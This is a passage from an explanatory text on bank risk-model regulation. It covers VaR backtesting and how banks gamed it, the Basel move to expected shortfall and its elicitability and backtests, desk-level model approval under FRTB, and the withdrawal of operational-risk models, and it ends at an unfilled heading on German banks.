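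In March 2013, a US Senate subcommittee published a 300-page report on the losses. According to passages quoted by Common Dreams (2013), traders, risk staff and analysts often attacked the bank's risk measures as too high and proposed changes that would lower them. Staff routinely reported that the portfolio had exceeded its risk limits, but the bank largely ignored these breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

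In late January 2012 the office was over its own VaR limit. Analysts had concluded that the existing model was too conservative, and the bank hurriedly adopted a new one. According to the Senate report, the new model immediately cut the portfolio's VaR by 50%. This ended the breach and allowed traders to take more risk. In May the bank found errors in how its staff had implemented the new model and went back to the old one. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* also raises the concern that the change may have left investors without adequate information about the bank's risks.

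The bank had set the limit itself, so the immediate benefit was permission to keep trading. The analysts may have sincerely believed that the old model overstated risk, and they may have been partly right. But the bank replaced the model in a hurry, while its result was an obstacle to trading. If a bank reviews its models only when they give inconveniently high figures, it will correct the errors that cost it money and leave the others. Its VaR will then drift downwards even if every correction is justified.

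Counting exceedances could have caught this quite quickly. If the old VaR was accurate and results followed a normal distribution, losses would exceed half of it on about 12% of days. About nine exceedances would therefore have been expected in the 70 or so trading days before the bank dropped the new model, the fifth of them around the end of March. But the supervisor would have needed to run the count on this portfolio alone, because the 1996 test covers a bank's trading as a whole, where profits elsewhere can hide one portfolio's losses.

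### Taking risks that VaR leaves out

A bank can also add a lot of risk while its VaR stays accurate, because VaR doesn't measure how large the losses are on the worst 1% of days.

Suppose a bank's trading results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $4.3 million, so its accurate VaR is $10 million. The bank then sells a kind of insurance against a market crash. On 999 days in 1,000 it earns $150,000 from this contract, and on the remaining day it loses $100 million. The contract gains about $50,000 a day on average, so it looks attractive.

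Losses must still exceed an accurate VaR for the whole portfolio on 1% of days. The contract accounts for 0.1% of days, which leaves 0.9% for the bank's other trading. Under a normal distribution, losses exceed 2.365 standard deviations on 0.9% of days, compared with 2.326 on 1% of days. The VaR is therefore 2.365 × $4.3 million, or about $10.17 million, minus the $150,000 that the contract earns on ordinary days, which comes to $10.02 million.

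The contract raises the bank's VaR by about $17,000 and its capital requirement by about $160,000. If the crash comes, the bank will lose more than its entire market-risk requirement of about $95 million.

The bank's own model would probably show even less risk. If it uses historical simulation with a 500-day window, there is a 61% chance that the window contains no such crash. In that case the model includes only the daily income, so selling the insurance lowers the VaR to $9.85 million and reduces the capital requirement by about $1.4 million.

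Counting exceedances would not reveal the risk of this crash. In 78% of years the crash doesn't happen, and when it does, it adds only one exceedance. Even a thousand years of data would not help if the bank reported the accurate VaR of $10.02 million, because losses would exceed it on 1% of days, as they should. Lopez's score, which increases with the size of the excess loss, would register the crash, but only after the bank had lost the money. To find the risk earlier, a supervisor would have to examine the positions or require a measure that includes the size of extreme losses, such as expected shortfall.

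Economists noticed this weakness early. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, warned that VaR may mislead regulators and in some cases increase risk. In the same year, Suleyman Basak and Alexander Shapiro published a theoretical model of an investor who must keep VaR below a limit. The investor's cheapest way to comply is to buy protection against moderately bad markets and leave the worst ones uncovered, because protection against those costs the most. The investor can therefore meet the limit without deceiving anyone and still lose more in the worst markets than an investor with no limit.

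There is less evidence that banks did this deliberately. At the four US banks for which O'Brien and Szerszen had data from before and during the crisis, extreme results were more often gains before June 2007 and more often losses afterwards. Two of the four had several extreme one-day losses. Banks that had sold a lot of insurance against a crash would have had such losses, but so would banks that held ordinary securities when markets collapsed. Daily totals of gains and losses can't show whether a bank chose its positions because VaR left out their worst losses.

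### Choosing the results used in the test

A backtest compares two numbers, and a bank can pass by improving either of them. For many years, customer fees improved the trading results.

Suppose a bank earns a steady $2 million a day in fees and its accurate VaR is $10 million, but it reports a VaR of $8 million. Its positions lose more than $10 million on 1% of days, and after fees the loss on those days is more than $8 million. The bank therefore averages 2.5 exceedances a year, the number the supervisor expects, although its reported VaR is 20% too low. If it reported $10 million, it would have an exceedance only when its positions lost more than $12 million, about twice in three years.

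*The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2011) examined how common this was, using the annual reports of the world's 200 largest commercial banks for 2005 to 2008. Of the banks that gave figures on their backtests, fewer than 6% used clean results, which exclude both fees and trading during the day. About 7% removed fees and 28% removed trading during the day.

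The number of exceedances depended heavily on the type of result banks used. Banks that used clean results averaged 6.12 exceedances a year and lost money on 122 days. Banks that included both fees and trading during the day averaged 2.14 exceedances and lost money on 65 days. The share outside the green zone was 23.5% in the first group and 10.8% in the second. About six exceedances a year means a multiplier of 3.5 instead of 3, so Frésard and colleagues calculate that clean results would raise the market-risk requirement by about 17%.

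Part of this gap may reflect which banks used clean results, since they were among the largest and the group was tiny. The 23.5% figure is what four annual reports out of 17 would give. After allowing for size, trading positions, country and year, Frésard and colleagues still estimate that clean results were associated with about 1.7 more exceedances a year. Comparing the same bank's results under both definitions would avoid the problem, and the Spanish bank La Caixa published both sets of figures. In 2007 it had eight exceedances with clean results and three with actual results. In 2008 it had five with clean results and nine with actual results, because trading during the day added more volatility that year than fees added profit. Using actual results therefore doesn't always favor the bank, though on average it did.

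The rules generally allowed what most of these banks did, so "gaming" may be too strong a word for it. But the banks had little wish to change. In 2006 US regulators proposed to exclude fees, commissions and net interest income from the test, and to use the results that unchanged positions would have produced. Most of the leading US banks agreed that this made more sense than the existing practice, but said it would be extremely burdensome.

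A supervisor can't detect this problem by counting exceedances, because the count is based on the faulty results. More sophisticated tests don't help either. In simulations, Frésard and colleagues found that when banks mixed other items into their results, standard tests rejected accurate models up to six times as often as they should, or only half as often, depending on what was mixed in. The regulator therefore has to specify which results banks must use. US regulators did so in a rule that took effect in 2013, seven years after they proposed it, so throughout the financial crisis they tested banks on results that still included fees.

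## Why regulators moved from value-at-risk to expected shortfall

Excluding fees made the exceedance count more reliable, but VaR still doesn't measure how large the worst losses are. The Basel Committee therefore replaced it with expected shortfall (ES) for setting capital. The rules use a 97.5% ES, which is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases.

If VaR_u is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with probability 1 − u, the expected shortfall at level α is

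ES_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u du, with u running from α to 1

The integral adds up the VaRs at every level beyond α, and dividing by 1 − α gives their average. If losses have a continuous distribution, ES is also the average loss on the days when the loss exceeds VaR_α. A bank that uses historical simulation with 500 past days would average the worst 12 or 13 results.

### Losses beyond the threshold

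The bank in the earlier example, with an accurate 99% VaR of $10 million, sold a contract that loses $100 million on one day in 1,000. This raised its VaR by only about $17,000. Its 97.5% ES before the sale is $10.05 million. After the sale, the worst 2.5% of days consist of the 0.1% on which the market crashes and another 2.4% on which the bank loses $9.97 million on average. The ES is therefore

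(0.1% × 100 + 2.4% × 9.97) / 2.5% = 13.6

or $13.6 million, about a third higher than before.

The calculation assumes that the bank's model includes the crash. If the bank uses historical simulation and its price history contains no such crash, the contract lowers both the VaR and the ES by $150,000. ES therefore corrects a fault in VaR but doesn't account for losses that are missing from the data.

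### Pooling risks

VaR can also rise when a bank pools independent risks. Suppose two bonds each have an independent 0.9% chance of losing 100. Each bond's 99% VaR is zero, because its chance of a loss is below 1%. The chance that at least one bond loses is 1 − 0.991², or 1.79%, which is above 1%, so the 99% VaR of the pair is 100.

The worst 1% of cases for a single bond consists of the 0.9% in which it loses 100 and another 0.1% in which it loses nothing, so its 99% ES is 90. The worst 1% for the pair consists of the 0.0081% of cases in which both bonds lose and another 0.9919% in which only one does, so the pair's ES is 0.0081 × 200 + 0.9919 × 100, or about 101.

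| | 99% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|
| One bond | 0 | 90 |
| Sum of the two figures | 0 | 180 |
| Both bonds in one portfolio | 100 | 101 |

In 1999 Philippe Artzner and three co-authors published *Coherent Measures of Risk*, which set out conditions that a sensible risk measure should meet. One condition is that the figure for a combined portfolio should never exceed the sum of the figures for its parts. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) notes that ES meets the conditions and VaR doesn't. A bank that had to hold capital against its VaR could eliminate the requirement for these bonds by placing them in two separate subsidiaries, without reducing anyone's risk.

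The example is close to the worst case for VaR. If results follow a normal distribution, pooling never raises a 99% VaR, and a large trading book is closer to that distribution than to two bonds. The argument about pooling seems to have mattered more to mathematicians than to regulators, whose stated reason for the change was the size of extreme losses.

### The Committee's reasons

Trading losses in 2007 and 2008 were larger than the capital banks held against them. In July 2009 the Basel Committee added a charge for stressed value-at-risk as a stopgap, in a package known as Basel 2.5, and then began a longer review. Its *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2012) proposed expected shortfall because it captures "tail risk", the risk of rare and very large losses, better than value-at-risk does.

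The Basel Committee's next consultation paper, *Fundamental review of the trading book* (2013), criticized the 1996 method more harshly. It concluded that the ten-day VaR had given banks an incentive to take on tail risk. The VaR also captured credit risk and illiquid markets poorly, and it rose and fell with recent prices, so banks entered the crisis with too little capital and faced rising requirements during it. The Committee thought the rules had come to depend too much on banks' "private view of risk".

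The paper also explained why supervisors had seldom used their strongest penalty, withdrawing a bank's permission to use its own model. The standardised approach could produce such a different capital requirement for the same portfolio that supervisors were left "without a credible option of removing model permission". The 1996 scheme depended on the threat of withdrawal because the multiplier alone doesn't make honest reporting profitable.

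The Basel Committee issued the new standard in January 2016, to start in 2019. It later postponed the start to 2022, and its *Minimum capital requirements for market risk* (2019) revised the parts that banks and supervisors had found hardest to apply. In March 2020 it postponed the start again, to January 2023.

### Why 97.5%

The Committee chose 97.5% for ES because it gives a broadly similar level of risk to the old 99% VaR. Under a normal distribution, the 97.5% ES is 2.34 standard deviations and the 99% VaR is 2.33. The Committee also expected the results to be more stable and often less sensitive to a single extreme observation. With 500 days of data, a 99% ES would depend on only five days.

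The 97.5% ES and the 99% VaR differ more when extreme results are more common, but for a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, the ES is still only about 5% higher. The Basel Committee (2016) estimated that the whole package would raise market-risk requirements by 22% at the median bank and by 40% on a weighted average, so most of the increase must have come from other changes. The Committee estimated that the 2019 version would raise requirements by an average of 22% over Basel 2.5 (*The market risk framework*, 2019).

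Two of the other changes affect how a bank calculates its ES. Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the ES must reflect the 12-month period since at least 2007 in which the current portfolio would have lost most. Many prices don't have records that go back so far. The bank therefore calculates the stressed ES with a reduced set of prices and scales it up:

ES = ES(reduced set, stress) × ES(full set, today) / ES(reduced set, today)

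Suppose the reduced set gives an ES of $30 million under stress and $10 million today, while the full set gives $12 million today. The ES used for capital is 30 × 12/10, or $36 million. The bank may not use a full-to-reduced ratio below 1, and the reduced set's ES must average at least 75% of the full set's ES. Because of the stress period, a bank can no longer lower its requirement just by waiting for calm markets.

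The Committee also stopped assuming that a bank can sell everything within ten days. Each type of price now has a horizon from 10 to 120 days, such as 10 for the shares of large companies and 60 for the credit spreads of risky companies. If every position in a portfolio has a 60-day horizon, the portfolio's ten-day ES is multiplied by √6, or 2.45.

Banks also get less credit for risks that offset each other. They calculate one ES for the whole portfolio and another for each broad class of risk, such as interest rates or shares. They then average the portfolio figure with the sum of the class figures. A bank with an ES of $10 million in each of two classes and $14 million for the whole portfolio must use $17 million.

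### What makes a forecast scorable

Critics objected that nobody could backtest ES. Their argument begins with scoring rules, which measure how far a forecast was from the outcome. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, pointed out that a forecaster needs to know either the scoring rule in advance or which feature of the distribution to report, such as its mean or a quantile. If the scoring rule doesn't match the requested feature, a forecaster trying to minimize the score will report something else.

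Let S(x, y) be the score when the forecast is x and the outcome is y, and let T be the quantity the forecaster should report. The score is consistent for T if, for every distribution of Y and every other report x,

E[S(T, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)]

where E is the average over the distribution. It is strictly consistent if only the true value gives the lowest average, a definition that *Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) states in full. A quantity is elicitable if it has a strictly consistent score. The mean is elicitable, because the squared error (x − y)² has its lowest average when x is the mean.

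VaR is elicitable too. *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) writes out the usual score for it. For a 99% VaR, the score is

- 0.01 × (x − y) if the loss y is no larger than the reported VaR x
- 0.99 × (y − x) if the loss is larger

If a bank reports a VaR of $10 million and loses $3 million, it scores 0.07. If it loses $15 million, it scores 4.95. A slightly higher report raises the score by 0.01 per $1 million on days without an exceedance and lowers it by 0.99 per $1 million on days with one. If p is the chance of an exceedance, these effects cancel out on average when 0.01 × (1 − p) = 0.99 × p, which gives p = 1%. The bank therefore gets the lowest, and best, average score by reporting the true 99% VaR.

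Under the pre-commitment approach from the 1990s, a bank's costs follow the same rule. In the earlier example, capital costs 2 cents a dollar and the penalty is $2 per dollar of excess loss, so the bank's total cost is twice this score plus an amount that doesn't depend on its pledge.

Counting exceedances doesn't have this property. Suppose a bank is as likely to lose money as to make it on any given day, and it reports a VaR of $1 billion on 98 days and zero on the next two. It can expect one exceedance in those 100 days, the same as an accurate bank, though none of its reports is useful. The problem would show up in the score at once, because each of the 98 days adds about 10 points.

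### Why no score works for ES alone

Gneiting showed that expected shortfall (ES) has no strictly consistent score, because two loss distributions can have the same ES while a mixture of them has a different one.

Suppose portfolio A always loses 10, so its 97.5% ES is 10. Portfolio B has a 1% chance of losing 25 and otherwise loses nothing, so its ES is 1% × 25 / 2.5%, which is also 10. If a coin toss decides which portfolio the bank holds tomorrow, the bank has a 0.5% chance of losing 25 and a 50% chance of losing 10. Its ES is then (0.5% × 25 + 2% × 10) / 2.5%, or 13.

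If a strictly consistent score existed, reporting 10 would give the best average score for A and also for B. For any report, the average score for the coin toss is halfway between the averages for A and B, so 10 would be the best report there too. But the true ES of the coin toss is 13, so a false report would get the best score. Therefore no strictly consistent score can exist for ES alone, and the same is true of variance.

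This seems to be a serious problem for self-reported risk when a bank reports ES alone, because no payment based only on that report and the bank's losses always makes the truth the bank's best answer. *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle* (2015), by Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel, proves that ES and VaR are elicitable as a pair, so a regulator can score a bank that reports both.

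The reason is that ES becomes an ordinary average once the VaR is known. Let v be the reported VaR at the 97.5% level, and for each day's loss y calculate

z = v + max(y − v, 0) / 0.025

The average of z is lowest when v is the true VaR, where it equals the true ES. One suitable score for a reported ES of e is ln(e) + z/e − 1. For any given v, the average score is lowest when e equals the average of z. This minimum falls as v approaches the true VaR, so the bank gets its lowest average score by reporting both figures truthfully.

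*Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes that scoring VaR and ES as a pair can only compare joint estimates, so a bank with a good ES estimate and a poor VaR estimate may score worse than a rival with the opposite fault. The same work mentions a third measure, the expectile, that is both coherent and elicitable on its own. An expectile is the threshold at which losses above it balance results below it, when the losses above are weighted more heavily. It is harder to explain to a bank's board than an average of the worst losses, and the Basel Committee didn't adopt it.

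A score also has no natural pass mark, because a bank in volatile markets will score worse than one in quiet markets even if both report perfectly. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) therefore proposed comparing each bank's model with a standard one on the same days. The Diebold-Mariano test checks whether the average difference between the two models' scores is larger than chance would explain. The bank's model is rated green if it is clearly better than the standard model, red if it is clearly worse, and yellow if the test finds no clear difference.

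Risk.net's *Cutting Edge introduction* describes the standardised approach as the benchmark for this test and quotes a practitioner who thinks the extra work is manageable. But the standardised approach gives a capital requirement, so a regulator would have to adapt it to produce a daily VaR and ES. A comparative test would also pass an inaccurate model if the benchmark were even less accurate.

### Backtests that don't need a score

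Carlo Acerbi and Balázs Székely, researchers at the financial data company MSCI, replied in 2014 that the critics had confused two tasks. A supervisor needs a consistent score to rank competing models, but not to check whether one bank's figures fit its losses. Supervisors had used the exceedance count for years, although it was not such a score. In a press release carried by Finextra, *MSCI develops methodology to backtest Basel Committee-mandated Expected Shortfall calculation*, MSCI also claimed that its method was more informative than the VaR backtest. MSCI had an interest in the result, but the distinction between the two tasks seems right.

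Two of their tests compare the losses on exceedance days with the reported ES. The first averages the ratio of loss to ES on those days and subtracts the average from 1. The second adds up the same ratios, divides the sum by the number of exceedances expected from an accurate model, and subtracts the result from 1. *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025) explains that both statistics average zero if the model is right and are negative if it understates risk.

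Suppose a bank reports a 97.5% VaR of $10 million and an ES of $12 million every day for 250 days. The expected number of exceedances is 6.25. If the bank has six, with an average loss of $12 million, the statistics are 0 and 0.04, so the figures look accurate. If one of the six losses is $100 million and the other five still average $12 million, the statistics fall to −1.22 and −1.13. Both cases have six exceedances, so only the ES tests detect the difference.

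These tests depend on the reported VaR, which determines the days they include. A supervisor also needs a model of how losses vary to set the threshold at which a result is too negative. Risk.net's *Backtesting expected shortfall* concludes that a rigorous backtest for ES can't exist but that a good approximation might be enough. One possible approximation is to check whether the average of the quantity z is above the reported ES. An error in the VaR can only raise that average, so it may make an accurate ES look too low but can't make an ES that is too low look accurate.

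*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) avoids the problem by testing VaR at several levels. The average of the VaRs at 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375% is roughly the 97.5% ES, although for a normal distribution the average is 2.19 standard deviations and the ES is 2.34. A supervisor can count the losses that fall between each pair of adjacent levels and above the highest. An accurate model should have about 1.6 losses a year in each of the four bands, so the test uses a little more information than a single count but still relies on few days.

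Scarce data is a more serious obstacle than the mathematics. ES needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy, because it is an average that depends on the few largest losses. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated ES from the past profits and losses of their five US banks, using a GARCH model and a method for extreme values. Before the crisis, the estimates were reasonably close to the average loss on exceedance days. During the crisis, the period for which regulators most wanted ES, the estimates were imprecise and too low.

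Most earlier tests also require the supervisor to decide in advance how many days to use. According to *On E-Backtesting* (2026), these tests often rely on restrictive assumptions about losses or reach their stated error rate only in large samples. The paper analyses a newer method by Qiuqi Wang, Ruodu Wang and Johanna Ziegel that avoids these faults and lets a supervisor check the result every day.

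The method works like a series of fair bets. The supervisor starts with an imaginary $1 and each day bets, say, 1% of the current amount that the bank's ES is too low. If the loss is below the VaR, the supervisor loses the stake. If it is above, the stake pays

(loss − VaR) / (0.025 × (ES − VaR))

times its value. With a VaR of $10 million, an ES of $12 million and a loss of $15 million, the payment is 100 times the stake, so the amount almost doubles. If the bank's two figures are accurate, the average payment equals the stake, and the supervisor can't expect to make money. The chance that the amount ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. Five losses of $15 million within 21 trading days would raise it to about $27, which is strong evidence against the bank's ES.

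The 5% limit holds however often the supervisor checks, unlike the Basel count, which has no protection against repeated checks. *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models* (2026) extends the method to banks that report only an ES. Without the VaR, evidence accumulates more slowly, but in simulations the method still detected ES figures that were too low. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) deals with forecasts that use machine learning on large sets of financial data, where errors in estimating the model can distort the test.

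But like Lopez's score, an expected shortfall backtest would reflect a once-in-1,000-days crash only after the bank had lost the money.

### Capital on one measure, tests on another

The Committee solved its problem by basing capital on ES while keeping a bank-wide backtest that counts losses above a one-day 99% VaR. The bank calculates this VaR from recent prices, whereas the ES comes from a period of stress and covers 10 to 120 days. The test therefore checks a related output of the bank's model rather than the figure that sets its capital. Carver's *Back-testing expected shortfall* reported that regulators considered this sufficient, but noted that the test leaves out the tail, which was the main reason for the change to ES.

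Testing the stressed figure directly would have been pointless, because an accurate one should be far too high for ordinary days. But under a VaR test, a bank whose model gets the 99% VaR right and badly understates the losses beyond it will stay in the green zone with too little capital.

As in 1996, a multiplier applies to the 60-day average. According to the chapter on tests in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, that multiplier depends on exceedances as follows. (The chapter calls the yellow zone "amber".)

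| Exceedances in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 1.76 |
| 7 | 1.83 |
| 8 | 1.88 |
| 9 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | 2.00 |

A supervisor may also raise a bank's capital requirement for weak risk management. The rules close some loopholes that banks had used. A bank must count exceedances using both actual and hypothetical results, exclude fees from both, and use the higher count. A day with a missing VaR or a missing result counts as an exceedance, so a bank can't lower its count by losing the data for a bad day.

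#### Tests for each trading desk

Supervisors now approve models desk by desk, which is the larger change. A trading desk is a group of traders with one strategy and one set of limits. Each desk compares its results with its VaR at 97.5% and 99%. If it has more than 12 exceedances at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5% within 12 months, the bank must use the standardised approach for all the desk's positions. Supervisors can therefore withdraw a model from one desk without replacing it for the whole bank, which makes the threat of withdrawal more believable.

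The limits of 12 exceedances at 99% and 30 at 97.5% are generous, since a desk with an accurate model should average 2.5 and 6.25. The probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* imply that a desk has a 51.8% chance of staying within the limit of 12 even if its 99% VaR really covers only 95% of days, which makes the VaR about 29% too low. If the VaR covers 97% of days, the chance is 96%. The limit of 30 is even easier to meet if results are normally distributed.

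A stricter limit would have caused many false alarms, because a large bank has dozens of desks. If the limit were four exceedances, a bank with 50 desks, all with accurate models, would see about five of them fail in a year. But the actual limit of 12 might not have caught JP Morgan's 2012 model in time. If that model reported half the true VaR, the portfolio would have reached its thirteenth exceedance after about 107 trading days, and the bank abandoned the model after about 70. A supervisor watching the desk would still have seen the count rising before then.

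#### The profit-and-loss attribution test

A desk must also pass a test that doesn't depend on rare losses. Each day, the bank uses actual price changes to calculate the profit or loss on the desk's unchanged positions, once with the risk model's simplified valuation and once with the fuller valuation the desk uses for its own accounts. If the risk model leaves out something important, the two results will diverge.

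The test uses two statistics from the latest 250 days. The Spearman correlation compares how the two valuations rank the days from worst to best, and it equals 1 if the rankings are identical. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic compares the share of days on which each valuation gives a result below a given amount, and it equals the largest gap between the two shares at any amount. A gap of 0.09 corresponds to about 22 days in 250.

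| Zone | Spearman correlation | Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | below 0.09 | The desk may use its model |
| Amber | neither green nor red | neither green nor red | The desk may use its model, with a capital surcharge |
| Red | below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | The desk must use the standardised approach |

The 2013 proposal compared the mean and variance of the unexplained difference instead. The Committee changed the statistics in 2019 because the earlier ones did not separate good models from bad ones well.

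This test gets useful information from all 250 days, while the exceedance count gets most of its information from two or three. It can quickly identify a desk that models the bonds of small companies as if they were a general bond index. But it checks only how the model values positions after prices have moved, not the probabilities the model assigns to those moves, so a desk that includes every relevant price but calibrates its VaR to a calm year will pass.

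Some instruments trade too rarely for their prices to be modelled. The bank must set capital for these using a stress scenario at least as cautious as the expected shortfall measure. If it has no scenario that the supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss, so a bank with too little evidence has to hold more capital.

#### Default risk

The Committee kept VaR for the risk that a bond issuer or other borrower defaults. The bank estimates the loss that it should exceed in only one year in 1,000, and the Committee feared that ES at such an extreme level would be too unstable. The Committee acknowledges in the rules that ordinary backtesting can't validate this estimate. Banks and supervisors must therefore rely more on indirect evidence, such as stress tests and scenario analysis, and must consider events worse than any in the historical record. Banks also may not use a default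 probability below 0.03%, even for a borrower with a perfect record.

### Adoption by late 2026

The new rules took effect in some countries years before others. US banks were still subject to VaR-based requirements in early 2026. The US banking agencies proposed their version of the new rules on 19 March 2026, after an earlier proposal in July 2023. A law-firm memo on Mondaq describes a standardised calculation as the default, with internal models allowed only for desks that have approval and pass quarterly tests. The main market-risk rules would apply to the largest banks and to others whose trading assets and liabilities are at least $5 billion (up from $1 billion) or 10% of their assets.

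The agencies expected the proposed package as a whole to lower the highest-quality capital that large banks need by 2.4%, but to raise the amount needed for trading-related business by 9.2%.

In Europe the timetable has slipped repeatedly. In mid-2025 the European Commission moved the start of the EU's market-risk rules to January 2027. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority planned to introduce most of its rules on the same date, but proposed delaying the part on internal models until January 2028. Its version also grants permission desk by desk. According to a policy text reproduced by Better Regulation, the nine firms and groups that responded on this part were generally supportive.

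The details of the US rules have put pressure on other regulators. Wilkes (2026), in *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves*, reported in September that market-risk experts thought several minor differences in the US version added up to a stronger incentive to use models. (FRTB is the industry's abbreviation for the new rules, after the title of the 2012 consultation.)

Some large banks already under the rules have stopped using their own models for this purpose. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, names the Swiss bank UBS and Canada's Bank of Montreal, which both chose the standardised approach and thought their regulators might still follow the softer US rules. Their choice suggests that for at least some sophisticated banks, the capital saved by a model no longer justifies the cost of running it and passing the tests. It also supports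 Ewerhart's warning that a regulator can demand only so much from a bank's model while the bank is free to give it up. The desk tests may improve models and risk reports, but only at banks that keep using their own models.

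## Where regulators gave up on banks' own models

UBS and Bank of Montreal gave up their market-risk models by choice. Regulators have withdrawn or restricted banks' models for some other risks, mostly where the outcomes that could test a model are rare.

In June 2004, the Basel Committee issued Basel II, a revised accord that extended the use of internal models to credit risk and operational risk. Credit risk is the danger that borrowers won't repay. Operational risk covers losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits, computer failures, clerical mistakes and natural disasters. For both, a bank's capital had to cover its one-year 99.9% VaR, the loss it should exceed in only one year in 1,000.

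### Why a bank's history can't test the 99.9% standard

Banks that modelled operational risk used the advanced measurement approach (AMA). The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), a chapter of its consolidated rulebook, required at least five years of a bank's own loss records, or three for a bank new to the approach.

Suppose a bank reports a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing more than $1 billion in any given year. If that is accurate, the chance of five years without such a loss is 0.999⁵, or 99.5%. If the true risk is ten times as high, the chance is still 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. Five years without such a loss therefore give a supervisor almost no evidence about whether the bank's estimate is accurate or ten times too low.

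A much longer record would still be weak evidence. Over 51 years, a bank with an accurate figure has about a 5% chance of at least one exceedance, while a bank whose risk is ten times the stated level has only a 40% chance. Accurate trading figures produce an average of 2.5 exceedances a year, but an accurate annual 99.9% figure would take 2,500 years to produce that many.

Pooling 25 years of records from each of a hundred banks would also give 2,500 years of data, but the years wouldn't be independent, because large losses often hit many banks together, as when courts penalise a common sales practice. The pooled records would test the banks' average accuracy and couldn't single out one bank whose figure was too low.

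A supervisor also cannot check a model against ordinary losses and then trust it for extreme ones. In the table, the chance of a loss larger than a given size falls with the square of that size in model A and with its 1.5th power in model B.

| | Loss exceeded one year in 10 | One year in 20 | One year in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $10 million | $14 million | $100 million |
| Model B | $10 million | $16 million | $215 million |

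Twenty years of records aren't enough to tell whether the one-in-20-year loss is $14 million or $16 million, yet model B requires more than twice the capital. The problem is worst where extreme losses are relatively common, and *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2014) reports that operational risk tends to have fatter tails than a bank's other risks. Mignola argued in *Uphill struggle* that measuring operational risk at the 99.9% level was not possible.

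The Committee acknowledged part of this difficulty in the rules. It warned that loss data could give unreliable 99.9% estimates for business lines with heavy tails and few losses, and it required banks to combine four kinds of evidence:

- the bank's own losses above a threshold, for example €10,000
- losses at other banks, from public sources or from data that banks pool
- scenarios, in which managers and risk specialists judge how large a plausible severe loss could be
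- business conditions and internal controls that could change the risk

A bank that has never had a rogue trader can learn from other banks' losses what one might cost, but someone has to decide how relevant each loss is. A bank might count a $2 billion fine at a competitor five times its size as $2 billion, as $400 million or not at all. The Committee also wanted banks to compare their experts' scenarios with actual losses over time, but the same shortage of extreme years limits that comparison.

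Supervisors could still check the process by asking whether the bank had recorded its losses fully, whether an independent unit had built the model, and whether auditors had reviewed it. A bank could pass all these checks with either model in the table.

### The end of the advanced measurement approach

The Committee didn't prescribe a statistical method for the AMA. A review published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Committee, described the flexibility as intentional and the resulting diversity of methods as natural in a young discipline. But the Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed to remove the AMA because it was inherently complex and because banks' methods differed so much that nobody could compare their results. These differences made risk-weighted assets more variable and eroded confidence in banks' capital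 ratios. According to Finextra's *Basel Committee issues proposed revisions to the operational risk capital framework*, the Committee also wanted to remove the AMA because it had left some banks with too little capital.

The Committee didn't list the lack of a backtest among these reasons, but it seems to explain most of them. If two trading models give different risk estimates for the same positions, a few years of daily results will usually show which estimate is too low. But two banks' operational-risk models can give estimates that differ by a factor of two for decades, with each bank still able to defend its own.

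In December 2017 the central-bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Committee endorsed replacing the AMA with a single standardised approach, according to BIS's *Governors and Heads of Supervision finalise Basel III reforms* (2017). The formula proposed in 2016 combined a bank's past operational losses with a measure of its size and business taken from its financial statements.

Some specialists thought this was a poor trade. *Discarding the AMA could become a source of op risk* accepted that the AMA had well-documented problems but quoted practitioners who called the Committee's response "tantrum-like". Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) tested the proposed formula on hypothetical and realistic cases. They found that it responded poorly to changes in a bank's risk. Although the reform was meant to reduce variability, they also found that the formula's results varied more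 across banks than those of the AMA method of fitting a distribution to loss data. But they compared the formula with only one AMA method, whereas the Committee objected to the whole range of methods banks used. Mignola had also argued that nobody could measure the 99.9% loss, so the more responsive method was not necessarily more accurate.

### How credit models set capital

Banks that model credit risk use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach. They don't estimate the one-in-1,000-year loss themselves. Each bank estimates the probability of default (PD), the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much it would be owed at that point and what share it would lose. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) gives the formula that converts the PD into a default rate for an extremely bad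 year:

N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

N is the cumulative normal distribution, G is its inverse, and R measures how closely borrowers' finances move together. With a PD of 1% and an R of 0.2, the formula gives 14.6%. If the bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, its loss in such a year is about 6.5% of its lending. The bank should already have covered the average loss of 0.45%, so it needs capital of about 6.1%, before an adjustment for the length of the loan. If it reports a PD of 0.75% instead of 1%, it needs capital of 5.1%, which is 17% less.

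Supervisors can check banks' estimated probabilities of default against actual defaults, which occur every year, but they can't check estimates for an extremely bad year in the same way. *Credit loss database reveals holes in Basel’s IRB formula* notes that the Basel Committee had to set the method without historical data to calibrate it.

Even a probability of default (PD) is hard to test, because defaults cluster in recessions. In the example, the average default rate is 1%, but under the formula's assumptions the rate is 0.5% or less in 52% of years. A bank that reported half the true PD for a large portfolio would therefore look accurate or cautious more often than not.

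### German banks before and after model approval

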